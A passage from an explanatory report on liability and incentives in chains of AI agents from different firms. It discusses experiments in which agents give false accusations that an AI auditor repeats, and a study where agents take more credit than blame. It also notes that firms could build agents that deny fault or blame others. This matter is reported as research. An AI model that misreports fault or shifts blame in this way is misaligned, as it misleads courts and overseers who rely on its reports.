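On these figures, the stronger instructions raise production by 2.1 soups in a team with this kind of culprit and lower it by 3 in a team without one, so they would increase average production only if more than 59 per cent of teams had such a culprit. Payments are different, because briefly delaying an honest payment usually costs far less than losing 100,000 dollars. Still, if one booking in a thousand goes wrong, agents would also treat the other 999 with extra suspicion. A full-loss rule could encourage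 every firm to make its agent watch all the others, which would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than the false alarms and delays caused.

### An auditor that repeats accusations

Arslan tested whether an AI auditor could work out which firm's agent was at fault after a loss in the simulated supply chain. The auditor, usually a version of the Chinese model Qwen3, read the original documentation and a report from each agent. Each report recorded whether the agent had raised an alarm, what kind of problem it had found, which step it suspected and what evidence it had.

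In one test, the auditor was told that there might be no defect. When the goods were sound and no agent had raised an alarm, it accused nobody in 7,996 cases. But when an agent had raised a false alarm about sound goods, the auditor often passed on the false accusation, naming an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of cases with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6 per cent with the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

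Arslan then looked at chains with a real defect and deleted only the clause in each report that gave the agent's opinion about which step was to blame. The rest of the report, including the evidence, stayed the same. The table shows how often the auditor identified the right step.

| Agents in the chain | Whether any agent named the right step | With the agents' opinions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
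| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When the agents were wrong, the auditor found the right step much less often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. When given only the raw documentation, the same auditor found the right step in about 60 per cent of the cases where the GPT-4.1 mini agents had missed it. The auditor could find the fault, but the agents' opinions misled it.

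Deleting the opinions can also reduce accuracy, because they are sometimes right. On these figures, deletion improves accuracy overall if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. In a simulated software supply chain, deletion helped even more when the agents were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right. More capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, still followed wrong opinions, and deleting these improved their accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points.

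A court that relies on agents' reports could make the same mistake, especially if an expert or insurer uses an AI tool to summarise them. Suppose the payments agent's report blames the travel firm, but the cause was the tool provider's corrupted records. The court should ask for the account number that each agent received and the result of each check, and treat an agent's opinion about fault as an allegation from the firm that runs it. Legal duties to keep logs will help much less if the logs mostly contain such opinions.

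Such mistakes would weaken the incentive to be careful, because a careful firm could lose in court when another firm's agent accused it. Firms would also have a reason to build agents that blame others.

Arslan found no sign that agents protected their own firm without such encouragement. With six firms, the GPT-4.1 mini agents correctly identified the source 37 per cent of the time when it lay in another firm but only 6 per cent when it lay in their own. But a similar pattern appeared when one firm owned every step, so it came from an agent's position in the chain and not from loyalty. These firms had no money at stake, however, and a real firm could instruct its agent to deny fault.

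Asking agents how responsible they were is unlikely to be a reliable alternative. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents in a game where bolder choices brought larger rewards and more danger. After each round, the partners divided the credit or blame. Both the agents and 764 people who had played the same game took more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave their partner's results more weight showed less of this bias. This link was weaker among the agents and disappeared once Okada and colleagues accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were.

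An agent's statements about its responsibility may therefore be weak evidence of how it will act, and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on them for oversight. They tested only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and measured compromise with a partner rather than checking.

Good records can also prevent errors. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had one model plan an answer, a second work it out and a third criticise it. Structured, traceable handovers improved accuracy in 17 of 24 set-ups. On programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone was right 99 per cent of the time. With Gemini in the first two roles and the weaker GPT-4o as critic, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, but structured handovers raised it to 98 per cent.

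These models are now old, but the example shows that an extra check can do harm when a weak checker makes the final decision, even if no agent is shirking. The agents in the experiment also faced no penalties, so the improvement came from how they passed on the work.

### Leaving the decision to one agent

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a group of agents can avoid diffusion of responsibility altogether only if a single agent makes the final choice. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one whatever the other agents did. Responsibility is diffuse when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

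Suppose the travel agent approves or refuses a payment, and the payments agent then decides, knowing the travel agent's choice. If the money moves only when both approve, either could have stopped a fraudulent payment by refusing, so both are responsible for it. If one approval is enough, either could have let an honest payment through, so both are responsible when it is blocked. The firms can avoid this shared responsibility by letting the payments agent decide alone and treating the travel agent's view as advice. Naumov and Tao prove that with two agents, shared responsibility can be avoided only if one of them is able to dictate the result from the start.

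With three agents, the dictator can be chosen along the way. For example, the customer's agent could choose whether the travel agent or the payments agent will decide. Only the chosen agent is then responsible, because the customer's agent can't control what the chosen agent will do. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship and prove that every arrangement without diffusion works like this, however many agents there are.

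The theorem assumes that agents act in turn and know everything the others have done, which is often untrue in a chain that crosses several firms. It also leaves out simultaneous votes. In a secret majority vote among three agents, no agent can guarantee the result alone, so by this definition none is responsible for it.

Under this definition, an agent is responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, regardless of how hard it tried. If both agents must approve a payment, a payments agent that ran every test but missed a clever forgery is as responsible as a travel agent that approved the payment without looking. The theorem does not imply that either agent will take less care because the other is also responsible, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Nor does it imply that an agent deciding alone will be careful.

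Removing the second approval can even increase the harm, because the second agent might have caught frauds that the first one missed.

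## Liability rules and proposals for agent chains

As of December 2026, a payments firm's liability for a fraud that nobody stops depends mostly on general laws on products, payments and negligence that predate agent chains. None of these laws contains a full-loss rule, so the compensation firms pay never adds up to more than the harm.

### The EU's directive on defective products

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new version applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product. Liability is strict, but an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The manufacturer and the maker of a defective component are both liable, with no upper limit on compensation.

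Suppose a family's AI agent sorts their photographs using another firm's faulty storage tool, which deletes them. Recovering the pictures costs 4,000 euros. If both makers are liable, Article 12 makes their liability joint and several, so the family can claim the full amount from either. National law governs how the two firms then divide the cost.

Small software suppliers can avoid contributing. If the toolmaker is a small enterprise, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff, it need not contribute if the agent's maker agrees in their contract to waive the right to recover anything from it. The family can still sue the toolmaker directly, but if they sue the larger firm, as they probably would, that firm bears the whole 4,000 euros. The larger firm then has a good reason to test the tool, while the toolmaker has little reason to improve it. This resembles the hospital and the surgeon in the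 theory of Carvell and colleagues.

Volunteers who develop open-source software outside any commercial activity are not liable, but a manufacturer that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for that product's defects. After a flaw like the one in Log4j, each manufacturer that used the code would be liable for the damage its own product caused.

The directive is less clear about tools that an agent finds on its own. The maker of a component is liable only if the component was within the main manufacturer's control. That includes components whose connection the manufacturer authorised or consented to, but the directive's preamble says that making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. If an agent can call any tool on the internet, the agent's maker may argue that it never consented to the particular tool the agent called.

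The company in the travel case could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. Money sent to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, which the directive leaves to other laws.

The directive doesn't require any firm to run a particular check either. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But the order covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a firm that kept no logs has no logs to disclose. The court can still presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

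The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI provider's fault caused harm. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, according to the website AIhub. A European company that loses money through an agent chain therefore depends on its contracts and on national law.

### California, Britain and Singapore

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that another firm was at fault. In the travel case, the payments firm could argue that the tool provider was at fault, but not that its own agent caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that AB 316 assumes a single AI system and leaves open how the rule applies when three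 companies' systems interact.

AB 316 doesn't set amounts or require checks, so a court would apply California's ordinary law. Under that law, a victim can collect all of a financial loss from any one liable defendant, though in injury cases each defendant owes only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. But California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract with each other. The customer's best claim may therefore be against the travel firm, the only one of the four that the customer dealt with directly.

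*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that applies proportionate liability to discrimination claims arising from automated decisions, dividing fault between developers and deployers.

Four British regulators, which oversee competition and consumer protection, finance, data protection and communications, published a joint statement on 30 October 2026 through the DRCF, their forum for cooperation. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) outlines how existing law applies to personal AI agents. A regulators' statement cannot create a new right to compensation, so existing law still determines who pays and how much.

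When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the consumer regulator said that the same consumer law applies to agents as to any other product, so firms must describe them clearly and offer fair terms (CMA, 2026). Its guidance for businesses that use agents comes closer to requiring a check. According to *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the CMA expects people to review their agents' performance regularly, including how they handle prices, refunds and complaints. Such a review might reveal that an agent often pays the wrong account, but only after it has made those payments.

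A payments firm also has to satisfy the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what it expects of firms and technology providers. Reed and colleagues note that British financial regulation makes individual managers answerable. This is close to what Thompson proposed. If the payments firm were a bank, a named manager might have to explain how its agent approves transfers.

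A British rule that took effect in October 2024 requires payment firms to reimburse people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to 85,000 pounds. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a company large enough to spend 100,000 dollars on a conference would probably not qualify.

According to Srinivasan, Singapore's January 2026 framework was the first government framework specifically for AI agents. Compliance is voluntary, and the framework does not change who owes compensation or how much. A travel firm would not owe compensation merely because it ignored IMDA's advice on human approval, though a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful firm does.

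European payments law has the clearest example of a required check. Since October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the customer approves a transfer, and warn the customer if the names differ. If a provider skips this step and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the customer. The comparison would probably have exposed the false account number in the travel case. But when an agent approves the transfer, the warning may reach only the agent. If the agent ignores it, the provider has still met its duty and owes no refund under this rule.

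Rossini (2026) concludes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that liability for agents still has important gaps, especially for the firms that develop the models.

### How contracts move the loss

Firms can redistribute a loss by contract, so a court's judgment does not settle who finally bears it. Suppose again that the four firms in the travel case are equally at fault and that the payments firm has paid the customer 100,000 dollars. With contribution, each firm bears 25,000 dollars.

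Now suppose the tool provider's terms include a liability cap, which limits what the payments firm can recover from it to 2,000 dollars. The payments firm bears the remaining 48,000. Suppose also that the travel firm has given the developer an indemnity, a promise to cover any claims arising from its bookings. The travel firm then pays the developer's share as well as its own.

| Firm | No contract terms | With the cap | With the cap and the indemnity |
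|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Tool provider | 25,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Travel firm | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Payments firm | 25,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |

The customer recovers everything in each case, but the firms have different reasons to be careful. With the cap, the tool provider can lose no more than if it had only 2,000 dollars. The payments firm could lose more and could insist that the tool provider verify changes to its records. This can work well if the payments firm chose the tool in advance and is better at supervising tools than their makers are at supervising themselves.

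Firms whose agents met during the task may have no agreed terms, or only standard terms that one agent accepted from the other. The travel firm's terms may also cap what its customer can recover. Business customers often have to accept such caps, but consumers have more protection. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

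Firms can also pass on a loss through the prices they charge. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then do their own safety work before competing for customers. Safety work makes accidents rarer, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

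In the basic version, only the travel firms pay for accidents. Suppose the provider could make an improvement that saves a travel firm 10 cents a booking, and the two have equal bargaining power. They split the gain, so the provider's fee rises by 5 cents. The provider makes the improvement if it costs less than 5 cents a booking.

Suppose the law makes the provider pay for the accidents instead. The provider then charges a higher fee from the start to cover them. The same improvement now saves the provider 10 cents, but the travel firm can bargain for half of that through a lower fee. The provider again gains 5 cents, so it makes the same decision. Tsoy shows that changing how the law splits existing liability between the provider and the firms affects the fees but not safety investment or anyone's profits. The provider still receives only part of the benefit of its safety work, so it may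 still invest too little.

By contrast, new liability for harm that no firm previously paid for makes accidents more expensive for the provider and the firms together, which gives them a reason to invest more. But it also makes the AI less profitable, and they may invest less if most of the cost would remain no matter how safe the model became.

In the model, the provider's safety work and a travel firm's are substitutes. Suppose the firm wants 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 60, so the firm adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the firm adds only 20. Its customers are just as safe, and they become safer once the provider contributes more than 100. A model provider can also charge every firm that benefits from an improvement. Log4j's volunteers gave their work away, so they had no such way to pay for an audit.

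Tsoy's result about splitting liability depends on the assumptions that the firms are all alike, that they pay for the AI model by usage, and that nobody goes bankrupt. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that a liable provider bargains with each firm over how much safety work the firm will do. Agents that meet in the middle of a task have no time for such bargaining. If the travel firms were too poor to pay for accidents, making a rich provider liable would in effect create new liability, and so could make the AI model safer.

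### Jurors who blame the AI

Even if AB 316 prevents a firm from blaming its AI, jurors may still blame the AI on their own. Nguyen and colleagues tested where jurors direct that blame when the law does not let them assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked each to act as a juror in two of four cases. In the four cases, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, an AI's weight-loss plan harmed someone, an AI leaked an author's manuscript, and another AI deleted business files.

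Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of these participants, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault among the other three.

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), at least some of its share of the blame moved to people other than the company, even though the company might be expected to take over that share, as an employer usually does for an employee. The user's share alone rose in 31 verdicts, the victim's alone in 23, and both in 17.

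Some of this increase is arithmetic, because without the AI the other parties' combined share has to rise to 100 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only the increases beyond that effect, and found them in 27 per cent of the verdicts. One participant first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share fell even though the AI belonged to it.

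In the travel case, the customer is both the user and the victim. If jurors shifted 10 percentage points of blame to the customer, most American states would reduce its compensation to $90,000. A few would award it nothing, because they bar claims by victims who are even slightly at fault.

In the last stage, some participants learned about joint and several liability, under which a company with only 1 per cent of the fault may have to pay the whole award. These participants had previously given the company no fault in 58 verdicts. They changed only two of those verdicts after learning the rule, although they could have assigned the company a little fault out of sympathy for the victim. Compared with participants who learned only about proportionate rules, they were an estimated 0.6 percentage points more likely to end up finding the company at fault, with a margin of error from 6 points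 less likely to 8 points more likely.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability but keep the joint rule for some kinds of pollution. The joint rule would protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim.

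The experiment gives some evidence that jurors would apply the rule honestly, but it did not test whether the rule makes companies more careful. Participants decided alone and did not learn how much money anyone had, whereas a real jury would often recognise a rich AI company. Each case also involved only one company, so the results do not show how jurors would divide fault along a chain.

### Five proposals

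In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) propose making developers and deployers jointly liable in one type of case. They distinguish systems that change little after deployment, such as a licence-plate reader at a car park, from those that need continual updates, such as a chatbot. They also distinguish problems that nobody using the system caused, as when a country redesigns its plates, from those people cause, as when a driver uses a fake plate.

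| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| Outside changes or missing data | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| People gaming or attacking the system | Deployer liable | Both jointly liable |

The planted account number belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. Kretschmer and colleagues argue that neither party can deal with such problems alone, because the deployer may be unable to correct the model and the developer cannot retrain it after every complaint. The two therefore have to work together on faster remedies. Developers would also be unable to transfer the duty to correct unlawful results to deployers by contract. According to Tsoy, however, they could still pass on the cost by raising their fees.

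This proposal does not cover the tool provider, whose corrupted records caused the loss. It could also help the largest developers. Kretschmer and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy burden on developers gives an advantage to firms that can more easily bear the legal risk.

Srinivasan suggests that a law could presume that the firm that built the agent directing the others bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. In the travel case, this is the travel firm, which the customer already knows, so the customer would not have to investigate the rest of the chain. The travel firm would want good records from every agent its own agent calls, because it could not rebut the presumption without them. But nobody at the travel firm chose those agents, and it may be the smallest business in the chain. Srinivasan offers the presumption as one option alongside joint and several liability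 and proportionate liability.

Nuclear law channels liability to a single party, the plant's operator. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator is strictly liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and victims generally cannot sue the supplier. The operator must carry insurance, and countries can limit how much it owes. The operator therefore knows it will have to pay, and dozens of suppliers don't each need to insure against the same accident.

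A similar rule for agents could channel liability to the payments firm. Reed and colleagues object to placing all regulatory duties on one party in an AI supply chain, because that party would be responsible for things outside its knowledge and control. The same objection applies to making one party pay all the compensation. A payments firm may deal with an unfamiliar agent for only a few seconds, whereas a nuclear operator can inspect its suppliers for years before it switches on a reactor. Suppliers also have less reason to be careful if victims cannot sue them, unless the operator requires them to be.

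Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would instead divide liability by how far each party's decisions shaped the harm. One model is Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. As Hilbert describes it, each contributor owes its share unless it can show otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on the firms helps victims because the firms hold most of the evidence.

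The real Superfund law is harsher than Hilbert's version. Courts can make one polluter pay for an entire clean-up unless it proves that the harm can reasonably be divided. Polluters have fought long lawsuits over their shares, even though investigators can sometimes count the barrels each one dumped. Shares would be harder to settle in the travel case, where any one of the four firms could have prevented the whole loss.

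Hilbert also mentions the American vaccine fund, which is funded by a tax on every dose. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could compensate victims of agent chains without a long dispute about fault, but it would give firms a reason to be careful only if those with worse records paid more.

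A requirement to keep logs and identify agents would work with any of these rules. Whenever one agent hands work to another, Srinivasan wants a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A standard form of identification would link each agent to a developer. Much of the technology exists, and Srinivasan argues that the law now needs to require it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published a common format for recording what agents do, and NIST, the US standards agency, has made agent identity a research priority.

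A court with these records could see whether the travel agent passed on the account number unchanged and whether the payments agent compared the names. The records would not show which agent should have run the check. Agents' opinions in the logs about who was at fault can also mislead a court, as Arslan's auditor experiments showed. Detailed logs may reveal customers' data and business secrets, which gives firms a reason to oppose sharing them.

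### The travel case under each rule

The table shows whether each rule or proposal would remove the four reasons for taking less care in the travel case. It assumes that the name check applies to the payments firm and that the nuclear-style rule channels liability to that firm.

| Rule or proposal | Paying only a share | Relying on others' checks | Not knowing whose job it is | Not expecting to pay |
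|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | No | No |
| AB 316 | No | No | No | Partly |
| UK statement and Singapore's framework | No | No | Partly | No |
| EU name check | Payments firm only | Payments firm only | Payments firm only | No |
| Joint liability of developer and deployers | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Presumption against the travel firm | Travel firm only | No | Travel firm only | Partly |
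| Liability channelled to the payments firm | Payments firm only | Payments firm only | Payments firm only | No |
| Hilbert's version of Superfund | No | No | No | Partly |
| Logs and agent identities | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Joint liability would let the customer collect the full 100,000 dollars from any one of the developer, the travel firm and the payments firm. If all three were equally careless, each would end up paying about 33,000 dollars, but under a negligence rule a firm that was the only careless one would bear the whole loss. The payments firm could still skip its own check because it trusted the travel firm's.

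With Hilbert's shares, each of the four firms would owe 25,000 dollars unless it proved it should owe less. If the tool provider had only 5,000 dollars, the customer would recover 80,000. A firm could no longer escape liability by keeping poor records, but it would still risk only a quarter of the loss.

Logs would help a court identify a careless firm. They would also help the travel firm rebut the presumption against it and so pass the loss to whichever firm caused it. Logs alone would not make any firm rely less on the others.

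The name check and the nuclear-style rule do most to stop the payments firm from relying on others, because the firm knows it will pay if it skips the check. The name check doesn't change the other firms' liability, but the nuclear-style rule removes it, so the developer, the travel firm and the tool provider would all have less reason to be careful under that rule. The payments firm could respond by refusing account details from any tool provider that doesn't verify changes to its records. Fewer frauds would then reach the payments firm, so it would catch fewer itself, but it would also have to turn away some honest tool providers that couldn't afford the verification.
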